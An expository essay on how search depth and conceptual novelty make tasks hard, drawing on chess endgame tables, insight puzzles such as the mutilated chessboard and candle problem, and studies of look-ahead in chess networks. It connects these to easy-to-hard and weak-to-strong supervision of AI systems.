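# Search Depth and Conceptual Novelty as Sources of Task Difficulty

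## Two ways a task can be hard, and why overseers compare them

Search depth and conceptual novelty can each make a problem hard. Search depth is the number of moves a solver must look ahead, under fixed rules, to recognise the right choice. Conceptual novelty is the need for an idea the solver does not yet have, such as an object, a definition, a method, or a way of framing the problem. The difference matters in AI safety because researchers want to know how AI systems will behave on tasks too hard for people to check, but many of their experiments use chess positions and graded exercises, where a hard case is often a longer version of an easy one.

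A chess ending illustrates depth. White has a king on c3, a rook on c4 and a pawn on b2. Black has a king on e4 and a rook on d1, and it is Black's turn. White can promote the pawn whatever Black does, but against the best defence it takes 60 moves. A sequence like this, which reaches its result whatever the opponent replies, is called a forced line. The pieces, rules and goal are the same as in any beginner's rook ending, and a solver with enough patience could find the win by working through the moves.

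In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, one could work out the winner by trying every sequence of moves. That method can't prove a rule for any number of heaps of any size, because there are infinitely many cases. The proof of the general rule is short, but it relies on an unusual quantity, the exclusive-or of the heap sizes. To compute it, write each size in binary, then put a 1 in every column that holds an odd number of 1s and a 0 elsewhere. With perfect play, the player to move loses exactly when the result is zero. Any move from zero changes only one heap, so it makes the result nonzero. From any nonzero result, the player can shrink some heap to make it zero. For example, 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, and their exclusive-or is 010, so cutting the heap of 3 to 1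 makes the result zero. An empty table also gives zero, so a player who leaves zero after every turn takes the last counter.

Charles Bouton published this rule in 1901. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, calls it the founding result of combinatorial game theory, and his solver's results matched the rule on all 512 positions with three heaps of up to seven counters. The proof takes a few lines once someone has thought of the exclusive-or, but without that idea they cannot even state the claim.

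### Game trees and solved games

A game tree is the usual way to represent looking ahead. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and the branches continue until the games end. A turn by one player is a ply. Chess players count one turn by each side as a "move", so a mate in two takes three plies (White, Black, White).

Search trees grow quickly with depth. In *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi*, Van Rijn and Vis (2016) counted the leaves of the search tree for Dou Shou Qi, a Chinese board game also known as Jungle, in which an average position offers about 20 legal moves. They found 24 leaves after one ply, 260,100 after four and 1,890,415,534 after seven, and the seven-ply search took nearly eight minutes. With alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique that skips branches that cannot change the result, they searched 14 plies in the same time. They estimated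 that a typical game lasts about 80 plies.

In a finite game with no dice and no hidden cards, the tree settles everything in principle. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo showed in 1913 that either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Every position *s* therefore has a value *v*(*s*) to the player whose turn it is: +1 for a forced win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a forced loss. If *T*(*s*, *a*) is the position after move *a*, then a strategy σ, which picks a move σ(*s*) in every position, is optimal exactly when

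−*v*(*T*(*s*, σ(*s*))) = *v*(*s*) for every *s*.

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and the opponent's gain is the first player's loss. A correct move loses none of the position's value for the player who makes it. In this sense, a game can have right answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion.

*Strongly solved Ostle*, a paper on a recent board game, distinguishes three degrees to which a game can be solved. A game is ultra-weakly solved when we know the value of its starting position, meaning the result under perfect play, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. It is weakly solved when we have a strategy that achieves that value from the start, as Jonathan Schaeffer's group found for checkers in 2007. It is strongly solved when we know the value of every legal position. Nobody has solved chess from its opening position in any of these senses, but chess positions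 with only a few pieces left have been solved.

### Building a table backwards from checkmate

An endgame tablebase lists the correct result, and usually the distance to it, for every position with few pieces. Richard Bellman proposed the idea in 1965. Haworth (2020), in *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*, credits Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis with the first working method, now called retrograde analysis, which starts from the end of the game and works backwards.

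King and rook against a lone king is the simplest useful example. A programmer's guide, Leapfrog's *Retrograde Analysis*, breaks the work into cycles, which go like this if White has the rook:

1. List every position in which Black stands in checkmate. These are "lost in 0".
2. Take back one White move. Every position from which White can step into the list is a win, because White needs only one good move.
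3. Take back one Black move from the newly won positions. What turns up are only candidates for a loss, since Black may have some other move that escapes.
4. Try every Black move from each candidate. If all of them lead to positions already marked as won for White, the candidate is "lost in 1". If even one does not, drop it for now.
5. Go round again from the new losses, and stop when a cycle adds nothing.

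Any position still unlabeled at the end is a draw. The resulting lines are forced because steps 2 and 4 require only one working move for the winner but require every one of the loser's moves to fail.

Garrido Merchán wrote such a program from scratch and counted 175,168 legal positions with the rook's side to move. In 1,512 of them, that side can mate in one move. There are 223,944 positions with the lone king to move, more than with the rook's side to move because a king may be in check on its own turn but not on its opponent's. In 22,244 of those, the game is already stalemate or the king can capture an undefended rook. The longest forced mate takes 16 moves, or 31 plies, the same maximum that Ströhlein found in 1970. The three position counts also match an independent public computation exactly. Such cross-checks are useful because endgame tables have occasionally contained errors.

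The program takes moves back one at a time and checks only one reply deep, and its label on a position 16 moves from mate is as certain as its label on a mate in one. A person analysing the same positions forwards would become less reliable with every extra move. With enough hardware, the method also scales to very large tables. Since 2018 anyone has been able to download Syzygy, a complete table for every ending of up to seven pieces. The seven-piece endings alone contain about 424 trillion positions, and in the deepest of them mate is 549 moves away.

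### The oversight problem

Chess tables are relevant to AI developers, who have a labelling problem of their own. Much of the training that turns a language model into a usable assistant relies on human judgement. Raters score the model's outputs, and training reinforces the ones they score highly. This works when the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, describes where human review stops working. If a model more capable than any person writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, a human reviewer cannot reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run. The reviewer can still score the code, but the score is no longer very informative. The oversight problem is that people can reliably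 label easy tasks but not tasks beyond their own ability, where they would most like to know what the system is doing.

One response is to label only the easier tasks. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model can excel at harder tasks when humans supervise it only on easier ones. They tested this on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, and provided solutions only for problems at levels 1 to 3. They argue that this imitates the real situation, in which many problems have known solutions but major ones, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, remain unsolved.

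People have already solved every level 5 problem in MATH, while the Millennium problems that remain open may need mathematics that nobody has invented yet. The experimenter treats both as hard problems without labels, but it is far from obvious that they are hard in the same way.

### Correct labels on easy tasks, or flawed labels on hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalization means training a model on easy problems with reliable labels and measuring how well it does on harder ones. It is easy to confuse with weak-to-strong training, the main subject of a study by Burns and colleagues. In weak-to-strong training, a small model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples, making some mistakes. A much larger model trains on those labels. The researchers compare it with the same large model trained on correct labels to measure how much the mistakes reduce its performance.

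A club chess player could supervise a machine in two ways. For weak-to-strong training, he would label every position, including deep endings that he misjudges. For easy-to-hard training, he would label only mates in two, which he almost never gets wrong.

The two schemes can fail for different reasons. When labels contain errors, the strong model may learn them, especially if they follow a pattern, as they do when a teacher labels easy examples well and hard ones badly. Easy-to-hard training gives the model no errors to copy, but the easy examples may contain nothing about what makes the hard ones hard. Burns and colleagues, who treat easy-to-hard generalization in an appendix, describe it as a case of covariate shift, in which the examples change but the rule for a correct answer stays the same. They say their main set-up has more to do with noisy labels and a shift in the concept being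 taught, and that it is unclear which of the two is more relevant to supervising superhuman systems.

Researchers also differ over what counts as "hard". *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) defines easy-to-hard generalization as keeping the same representation of a procedure while changing its complexity, such as training on three-step plans and testing on five-step ones. It treats a change of representation as a separate problem. By "representation" it means the form in which a procedure appears, which is narrower than the stock of concepts a solver brings to a problem. Still, such a definition excludes any task whose solution needs a new way of describing it. Other work uses existing ratings, such as the MATH levels or the ratings that chess websites compute from how often people solve each puzzle. The findings also conflict. *Revisiting Generalization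 Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites some studies in which easy training data does almost as well as hard data and others in which hard data works better.

### What a solved game offers an experimenter

Testing a model above human level is hard because someone has to mark the answers. Expert judgment is the only answer key for research and policy, but chess endings have an answer key that is more accurate than the experts.

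Endgame tables have shown chess experts to be wrong more than once. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a lone knight could hold a draw against two bishops by setting up a fortress. The tables show a general win for the bishops, although it can take 78 moves. Queen against rook was thought to be a routine win for the queen. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win it from a winning position against the chess computer Belle, which defended from a table. *Chess endgame statistics* recounts that he gave up after 45 moves, when he realised that he would overrun the fifty-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. His moves would have been poor demonstrations for a training set.

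The other advantage is that the answers are already sorted by depth. With a table that stores the distance to mate, an experimenter can train on wins of up to five moves and test on wins of twelve, with no dispute about which are deeper. Machine-learning researchers have had such data for decades. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chess (King-Rook vs. King)* (1994) holds 28,056 positions labeled with the depth of the win. That is about an eighth of Garrido Merchán's count with the lone king to move, as expected if rotations and mirror images count once. Garrido Merchán chooses games for much the same reasons, namely that an exact answer lets an experimenter determine correctness instead of estimating it, and that how far ahead a competent player must look is objective. Answers are also easy to check. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), a scheme for ranking language models with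 challenges that a computer can verify, gives as one example finding the best move according to the Syzygy table, which takes a few lines of code to look up.

Nothing comparable exists for the tasks that worry overseers most. Nobody has a table of correct policies, or a count of how many steps a mathematician is from a useful definition. So experimenters measure what they can, using positions where the hard cases have the same pieces and rules as the easy ones. They then have to decide whether good play on deep positions, by a model trained on shallow ones, is any evidence about research, proof or policy tasks that need a new idea.

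## Search depth: what a long forced line demands

A chess player who calls a problem deep could mean that checkmate is many moves away, that an engine has to search for a long time before it picks the right move, that there are a huge number of positions to check, or that most people get it wrong. These usually increase together, but there are enough exceptions that a result about one may not hold for the others.

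### Four measures of depth

The simplest measure is depth to mate, the number of moves to checkmate when both sides play optimally. It depends only on the position and the rules, not on the solver's skill.

Search depth depends on the solver as well. A chess engine looks ahead a set number of plies, scores the positions it reaches, and works back from the scores to choose a move. The scores come from an evaluation function, a formula or network that estimates who is winning without looking further ahead. Engines normally repeat this search at increasing depths, first one ply, then two, then three. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, explains that the repetition is worthwhile because the best move at one depth is frequently still the best at the next, and trying it first lets the engine skip more of the tree.

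The search depth of a position *s* for a given engine is the smallest *d* such that *m*ₖ(*s*), the move the engine chooses after searching *k* plies, is correct for every *k* ≥ *d*. The definition requires every *k* ≥ *d* because an engine can choose the right move at three plies by luck, drop it at five, and return to it at eleven. If it keeps that move from eleven plies onward, the search depth is eleven.

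The search depth needed to find the right move can be far smaller than the depth to mate. Suppose White has a forced mate in 30, Black is attacking White's queen, and the only move that saves the queen also keeps the mate. A two-ply search will find that move without reaching the mate, because every other move loses the queen on Black's next turn.

The number of positions to examine is a third quantity. If every position offers *b* moves, a search of *d* plies covers about *b*ᵈ lines, and in chess *b* is roughly 30. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this a great deal. One good reply is enough to refute a bad move, so the engine can ignore the other replies, and in the best case it examines only

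*b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1

lines, where the brackets round *d*/2 up and down. That is roughly the square root of the full count, or equivalently twice the depth for the same work, as Van Rijn and Vis found in Dou Shou Qi. Engines save more work by storing positions they have already searched, since different move orders often lead to the same position.

The last measure is how hard people find the problem. Lichess, a free chess website, rates every puzzle on the same kind of scale as its players. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021), which packages the puzzles as training data, describes how the ratings are made. Lichess ran the Stockfish engine over 200 million games to find positions with a sequence of unique best moves. Each puzzle starts with a provisional rating, and each attempt is then treated as a match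 between the puzzle and a user. The puzzle gains points when the user fails and loses points when the user succeeds, and its rating settles after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below a puzzle should solve it about one time in eleven.

### A ten-move line can be easier than a three-move line

A long forced mate can have far fewer lines to search than a short unforced one. In a mate in ten where White chooses between two checks on every move and Black always has exactly one legal reply, only White's ten moves add branches, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lines. In a mate in three where both sides have thirty plausible moves on every turn, White moves three times and Black twice, so there are 30⁵ = 24.3 million lines.

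| | Mate in ten, forced replies | Mate in three, open position |
|---|---|---|
| Length in plies | 19 | 5 |
| Lines to search without pruning | 1,024 | 24,300,000 |
| Lines in the finished proof | 1 | 900 |

The bottom row gives the number of lines needed to check a known solution, with one White move in each position and every Black reply. The mate in ten has one such line, which a beginner could play through on a board. The mate in three has 30 × 30 = 900. An engine searching for the mate in three would examine 27,899 lines even with the best possible pruning.

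The example relies on White knowing to look only at checks. If White considered thirty moves on every turn of the longer problem, there would be about 590 trillion lines, far too many to search even with forced replies. Players learn to look at checks first, and here that habit reduces the difficulty more than the length of the line increases it.

There is no reason to expect the number of moves to predict how people will do. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) make the same distinction about the Lichess ratings, which order puzzles by human difficulty, not engine depth. They add that predicting a puzzle's rating from the board is a research task in its own right. Presumably it would not be one if counting the moves in the solution worked well, but this is only indirect evidence. A proper test would hold the length of the solution fixed and measure how much the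 ratings varied.

A sacrifice, a move that gives up a piece for a later gain, seems to make a line harder without making it longer. To find hard puzzles, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, kept only those that a small chess network failed to solve and a stronger one got right. The opponent's reply landed on the square the solver had just moved to in 47% of the original puzzles but 83% of the filtered ones, largely because the solver in the filtered set so often starts by offering a piece for capture. This finding is about networks, but club players will recognise the problem, because they can see the loss at once but not the gain.

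### People against perfect play

Playing against a tablebase is a harsher test than solving puzzles, because the defender never makes a mistake that shortens the game. After failing to win with queen against rook, Browne studied the ending and tried again about two weeks later. This time he captured the rook on his fiftieth move, the last that the rule allowed. He had evidently learned something in between that worked against a perfect defender.

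Perfect play can contain ideas that people could state as well as a very large number of correct moves, as king and rook against king shows. Chess manuals teach a one-paragraph method for this endgame, in which the player uses the rook to confine the enemy king to one side of the board, brings up their own king, and gives check when the kings face each other. A player who follows it with a little care can skip most of the search and still win every time, though often not in the fewest moves.

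Compressing the ending into something that needs no search is much harder. Garrido Merchán asked a language model to write out every weight of a small neural network from the rules of a game, with no training. He tried this for ten networks, including two for chess endings. The chess networks succeeded 84.9% and 100% of the time on the simplest tactic, a single move ahead, but only 0.57% and 9.13% of the time in full play against a resisting opponent. A program with the same hand-set evaluation and two plies of search beat the constructed network in every game. The only exact network for either ending needed a stored entry for every position, which makes it a form of tablebase.

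This doesn't prove that no short rule exists. Garrido Merchán notes that his constructions give only an upper limit on the size of network a game requires, and a cleverer construction might be smaller. But it does suggest a useful standard for an idea about an ending, which should be short enough to state and should choose good moves in positions its author never looked at. A table entry meets neither condition. For the win that takes 549 moves, the table gives a correct move at every turn and a number that goes down by one, with no explanation of why one king move is better than another.

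People can be wrong about chess endings in ways that only a deep search reveals. Horwitz and Kling's fortress was a clear idea, but its refutation was far too long for anyone in 1851 to find by analysis.

### Search inside a single pass

Since about 2018, researchers have shown that a trained network can replace a surprising amount of an engine's search, so it is less reasonable than it once was to think of the engine's knowledge and search as separate parts. The clearest demonstration is *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, in which Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a network to play chess without looking ahead in the usual sense.

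Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single machine 8,864 days. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, then learned to predict these estimates directly from the board. To play, the program runs a trained network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. Each run is a forward pass, a fixed number of calculations from input to output, and the program never examines the opponent's replies.

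The largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught chess program, solved 95.6% searching with 400 simulations per move. The network hadn't memorised the answers, since only 1.33% of the starting positions appeared in its training data. In blitz games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. But its rating against other programs was 2299, and Miłosz and colleagues point out that online blitz ratings run well above over-the-board ratings. Nobody had tested any of these networks at classical time controls.

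The network could also replace search only up to a point. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers, the successive stages of calculation in a forward pass, while keeping the total parameter count fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with eight layers, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. If extra layers simply gave the network extra plies, accuracy should have kept rising. Stockfish, which searches, solved 99.8% of the larger puzzle set, and the researchers did not know whether further scaling would close the gap.

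High accuracy on these puzzles doesn't show how a network solves them. It could use thousands of rules of thumb about what good attacking positions look like, or it could represent the moves that come next. Jenner and colleagues looked for the second possibility in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. They studied the network that proposes moves, without the search the engine normally runs with it.

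Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board, so researchers can test where it stores information. Jenner and colleagues changed a puzzle's board slightly so that the winning move no longer worked. They ran the network on both versions, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered version into the run on the original. If the network's confidence in the right move fell sharply, that square's numbers had held important information.

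The important squares included the one where the player's next move would land, two plies after the move under consideration. Overwriting the network's internal numbers for that square in a middle layer had an average effect big enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. Apart from the square changed on the board and the destination of the first move, no other square had nearly as large an effect. The researchers also found a component that passes information from the later square back to the earlier one. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal numbers identified the later square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights.

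This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. It comes from tactical puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. It also follows a single line of play, so it doesn't show that Leela compares alternatives as a search would. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth and seventh plies as well, though the seventh was faint and seemed near the limit of the network's look-ahead. In puzzles with two possible winning lines, damaging the information about one often made the network switch to the other.

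His results also show that length alone explains little about how the network processes a line. Among lines of five plies, the final square mattered a lot when the opponent had just captured the piece that moved on the third ply. It hardly mattered when the fifth ply was a capture on the square where the opponent had just moved.

### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

In many cases, a network fails a puzzle for some reason other than the solution being too deep. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each layer. They found thousands of puzzles in which the network would have played the right move at a middle layer but not at the final output.

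Look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the later layers shifted towards safer moves. Most of the lost solutions were sacrifices, checks or captures. In a general set of puzzles, 57% of those the network lost in this way involved a sacrifice, against 26% of those it solved. Many of the lost solutions were also short. Of the 8,648 lost puzzles in a larger collection, 45.6% ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers to weaken its preference for safety, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions without needing more depth.

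*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) describes an even shorter example from a newer Leela network, a position where a queen move gives checkmate at once. This is as easy as a chess problem can be by any of the measures based on counting moves, but the network assigned 28.8% to the mate and 35.8% to a pawn capture.

Such misses are rare, and depth does matter on average. Lin and colleagues and Miłosz and colleagues both tested the same network on mates of increasing length, without search:

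| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, Lin and colleagues | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |
| Solved, Miłosz and colleagues | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Part of this decline comes from the scoring, because Miłosz and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if the network plays a winning move at every turn, and a longer mate gives it more chances to make a mistake. But the first move also gets harder to find. If the position after a good first move is a typical mate in four, then dividing the success rate for mates in five (58.0%) by the rate for mates in four (77.2%) gives a rough success rate of 75% for the first move of a mate in five. The same calculation gives about 94% for the first move of a mate in three.

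The two figures for mate in five are oddly far apart. Lin and colleagues drew their puzzles from Lichess's mate-in-five category, which also contains longer mates, whereas Miłosz and colleagues kept only mates in exactly five. If difficulty simply rose with length, Lin and colleagues' score should have been the lower of the two, but it was higher. The groups may have scored the answers differently, so I would not put much weight on the gap.

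### Depth depends on what the solver has learned

A solver with a perfect evaluation function would never need to look more than one ply ahead. It could try each legal move, look up the value of the resulting position, and pick the best move. A program with a tablebase plays this way, so it can win a position that is 549 moves from mate with a search depth of one.

The table has to store distances for this to work, because knowing which positions are won is not enough to make progress. Ruoss and colleagues had this problem because they recorded every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, whatever its length. One of their networks chose a mate in five over a mate in three, and since it had no memory of its plan, it could keep switching between winning moves without ever finishing the game. To address this, they used Stockfish when the top five moves all looked certain to win.

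Most solvers need more search than a tablebase and less than a beginner, and training can reduce the amount they need. Jenner and colleagues kept 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network could solve in a single pass and a smaller related network could not, so only the smaller network needs search to solve them. Miłosz and colleagues reduced the search that a single network needed for some positions by training it for about two thousand more steps on games against itself. Its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81% with no search added.

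In 71% of the puzzles the original network failed, the right move was already its second choice, and the training mostly moved these second choices up to first. It recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. Training on puzzles alone raised puzzle accuracy further, from 93.9% to 96.8%, but lowered the network's rating in ordinary games by about 260 points.

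All of this still depends on earlier search. Stockfish did years' worth of it to label the positions for Ruoss and colleagues, and the network then reused the results on new boards. A strong player's intuition similarly comes from many hours spent working out lines that the player no longer has to work out.

Depth to mate determines only part of what a test measures. An experimenter who trains a model on mates in two and tests it on mates in five knows exactly how much longer the test solutions are, but may not know how much further the model has to look ahead. That amount can also change during training.

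## Conceptual novelty: when the solver lacks the right idea

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began to study problem solving as a kind of search. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, writes that their approach dominated the field for more than three decades. The approach centers on the problem space, which consists of the states a problem can be in, the operators that turn one state into another, and the goal. In a chess ending, the states are positions, the operators are legal moves, and the goal is checkmate. A solver applies operators until it reaches the goal, using rules of thumb to decide which to try next.

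The theory covers only what happens once the solver has settled on a problem space. Newell and Simon acknowledged this limit in 1972, as Wolf, Beskin and Dietrich point out in *Does Meta-space Theory Explain Insight?* (1995). But someone has to decide what counts as a state and what counts as a move, and two people can decide differently about the same problem. A solver's representation of a problem consists of the objects, moves and goal the solver uses to describe it.

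In these terms, the idea the solver lacks is a representation. Suppose a solver can examine at most *B* states, and let *c*(*R*) be the number it must examine to settle a problem in representation *R*. Greater search depth usually raises *c*(*R*) without changing *R*. A problem requires conceptual novelty when *c*(*R*) is larger than *B* for every representation the solver has, but smaller than *B* for one it lacks. If *c*(*R*) is only slightly too large, a faster computer can replace the missing idea. If it is enormous or infinite, the task is insight-limited, meaning that more search within the present representation helps little.

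### Thirty-one dominoes on a damaged chessboard

The standard example is a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black posed in 1946. Two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, leaving 62 squares. The solver must determine whether 31 dominoes can cover them, if each domino covers two adjacent squares.

Most people start by placing dominoes. In their problem space, a state is a partly covered board, an operator adds a domino, and the goal is a full covering. They can search systematically by always covering the first empty square, reading along the rows from the top left. The squares directly above it and to its left are already covered or missing, so the domino has to extend right or down. With at most two choices for each of 31 dominoes, there are at most 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, sequences to try. That is too many to try by hand, but a computer could easily search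 them all and show that no covering exists, though not why.

Every domino covers one white square and one black square, wherever it lies. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. After 30 dominoes, two squares of the same colour remain. They can't be adjacent, so the last domino never fits.

In the new representation, a state is a pair of numbers that count the uncovered squares of each colour. The search starts at (30, 32), every domino subtracts one from both numbers, and the goal is (0, 0). The solver now has to check only one sequence of 31 states, which ends at (0, 2), instead of billions of sequences.

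On a board of 60 by 60 squares, the upper limit on the first search rises to 2¹⁷⁹⁹ sequences, while the colour argument stays the same length. The first search would never finish proving the result for boards of every even size. The colour argument also covers the removal of any two squares of the same colour, so it easily passes the test for an idea about a chess ending, which is that it should be short and work in cases its author never looked at.

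The colouring argument has limits too. The mathematician Ralph Gomory proved that if the two missing squares have different colours, dominoes can always cover the rest. But with four squares missing, two of each colour, a covering may not exist. For example, if the missing squares are both neighbours of a corner and any two other squares of the corner's colour, no domino can cover the corner.

John McCarthy proposed the puzzle in 1964 as a hard test for automated proof. In *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999), he used it to illustrate a definition of creativity that applies to solutions instead of people. By his definition, a solution is creative if it involves concepts found in neither the problem statement nor the general knowledge surrounding it. He added that creativity and difficulty usually go together but are not the same.

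### Bread and butter

If people fail at the puzzle because they lack the right representation, a hint about the squares should help them even though it doesn't shorten the search. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon tested this in *In Search of Insight* (1990) with four versions of the board: a blank grid, one with squares in two colours, one with the words "black" and "pink" on alternate squares, and one with "bread" and "butter" instead. People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as people with the blank one, and the other two groups fell in between.

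All four groups had the same squares, dominoes and number of possible placements, so search depth can't explain the difference. The groups differed in how easily they noticed that there were two kinds of square. The words probably worked better than the colours because people expect a chessboard to have two colours and don't look for meaning in them, whereas "bread" and "butter" make people wonder what the labels are for.

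The people who solved the puzzle quickly had usually noticed early that a domino covers one square of each kind and that the missing squares are of the same kind. They also noticed a wider range of features that stayed the same across attempts. Failed attempts reveal one such feature, since anyone who places 30 dominoes always has two squares of the same colour left over. A search that can't succeed may therefore still help the solver find a better representation.

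Kaplan and Simon concluded that people first search for a solution within one representation of the problem and, when that goes badly, search a space of possible representations for a new one. They proposed four rules of thumb for this second search, such as switching to something different and looking for features that don't change. They also accepted that the second search must be narrow, because people cannot generate every possible representation.

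Wolf and colleagues object that no observation could prove this theory wrong. Whatever someone does, a psychologist can add a representation or a rule of thumb that accounts for it. Even a theory in which people never change representation would fit, because the second space could have only one state. They argue that the theory leaves out the important parts, including how people produce representations and how they decide that one isn't working.

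The objection is a fair criticism of the theory as Kaplan and Simon left it, but it doesn't undermine the experiment, which Wolf and colleagues consider valuable. They suggest that the crucial step may be noticing the pairing of squares, and that the new representation may mainly be a way to express that pairing. If so, people who are told which representation to use but haven't seen why the pairing matters should still struggle. A test could show this prediction to be false, which makes it more useful than the general claim that people search for representations.

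### Impasse and restructuring

People often describe being stuck on such a puzzle and then seeing the answer all at once. In the early twentieth century, Gestalt psychologists called this change "restructuring", because the solver reorganises how the parts of the problem fit together. Stellan Ohlsson later developed this idea into a theory of representational change. According to *Search and insight processes in card sorting games*, the theory extends Newell and Simon's account and gives two main reasons why a first representation goes wrong. People group the elements into the wrong chunks, or their past experience leads them to impose constraints that the problem doesn't contain.

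Karl Duncker's candle problem is an example of a bad chunk. The solver has a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and must fix the candle to a wall so that it burns normally. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle in it. Kaplan (1988), in *AHA!*, reports two experiments on the problem. Everyone in Duncker's study solved it when the tacks lay outside the box, but only 42.9% did when the box held the tacks. Sam Glucksberg and Robert Weisberg later showed people a picture of a full box and varied only the labels. When every object had its own label, 95% of people used the box in their first solution, compared with 65% when there were no labels and 54.3% when the only label read "tacks".

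The nine-dot problem shows the effect of an imaginary constraint. The task is to join nine dots, arranged in a square, with four straight lines and without lifting the pen. The lines have to run past the edge of the square, but people tend to stay inside it, which removes operators from their problem space that the instructions allow.

During an impasse, people are also poor at judging their progress. *Problem solving stages in the five square problem* describes this as one of the signs that distinguish insight from ordinary analysis. A chess player who has worked out the last three moves of a mate in five knows that two are missing, but someone staring at the box of tacks can't tell whether they are seconds from the answer or will never find it.

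Psychologists disagree about whether finding the right idea requires a special mental process. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* contrasts Ohlsson's theory with the "nothing special" view, which it attributes to Kaplan and Simon. On that view, insight problems are hard because their search spaces are huge or poorly defined, and solvers need the right rules of thumb. Kaplan built a small neural network that partly supports this view. The network had no separate mechanism for insight, but it had difficulty with the same versions of the candle problem as people did. It needed four attempts when every object had a label and ten when none did. When only the tacks were labelled, it got stuck after eleven attempts.

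However, Kaplan had built both ways of seeing the box into the network, with one unit for a box of tacks and separate units for a box and for tacks. The network also had a unit for every physically possible action, including the right one. So it could switch to a representation it already had, but it did not produce a new one. The people in these experiments may also have only switched representations, since presumably they all knew that a box can hold a candle.

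### A familiar mate that hides a shorter one

Experts can get stuck too. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet published experiments in which strong chess players looked for the quickest win in a position with two solutions. One was a smothered mate, a well-known five-move sequence in which White sacrifices the queen to make Black block its own king's escape. The other was a less familiar mate in three. Every player soon saw the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter.

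The researchers gave those who failed a second version, with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this version. The three researchers report how many people found the mate in three in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, where *Einstellung* is the German term for a fixed mental set:

| Players, with standard deviations above the average | Familiar mate available | Familiar mate removed |
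|---|---|---|
| International Masters (+5) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (+4) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters (+3) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (+2) | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (+1) | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

When the position contained the familiar mate, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters did about as well as Class B players. By this comparison, knowing a good solution lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill. Other positions gave similar results, including when players had to find the best move instead of the quickest mate.

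Eye movements suggest why. Bilalić and colleagues tracked the eyes of another group of Candidate Masters, who all missed the shorter mate when the smothered mate was available. They kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate even while they believed they were looking for alternatives, so the first idea was still directing their attention. Experts who had seen the two-solution version first were also slower afterwards, taking 78 seconds to find the mate in three once it was the only one left, against 37 seconds for a comparable group who had not.

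Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, independently repeated the test with 17 experts and 17 club players. In a position where the familiar move was good but not best, eight people in each group chose it. In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder, and every expert avoided it. Fixation seems to be strongest when the first idea works well enough that the player isn't forced to give it up. The result for the good-but-not-best case comes from a single position, though it agrees with the earlier results.

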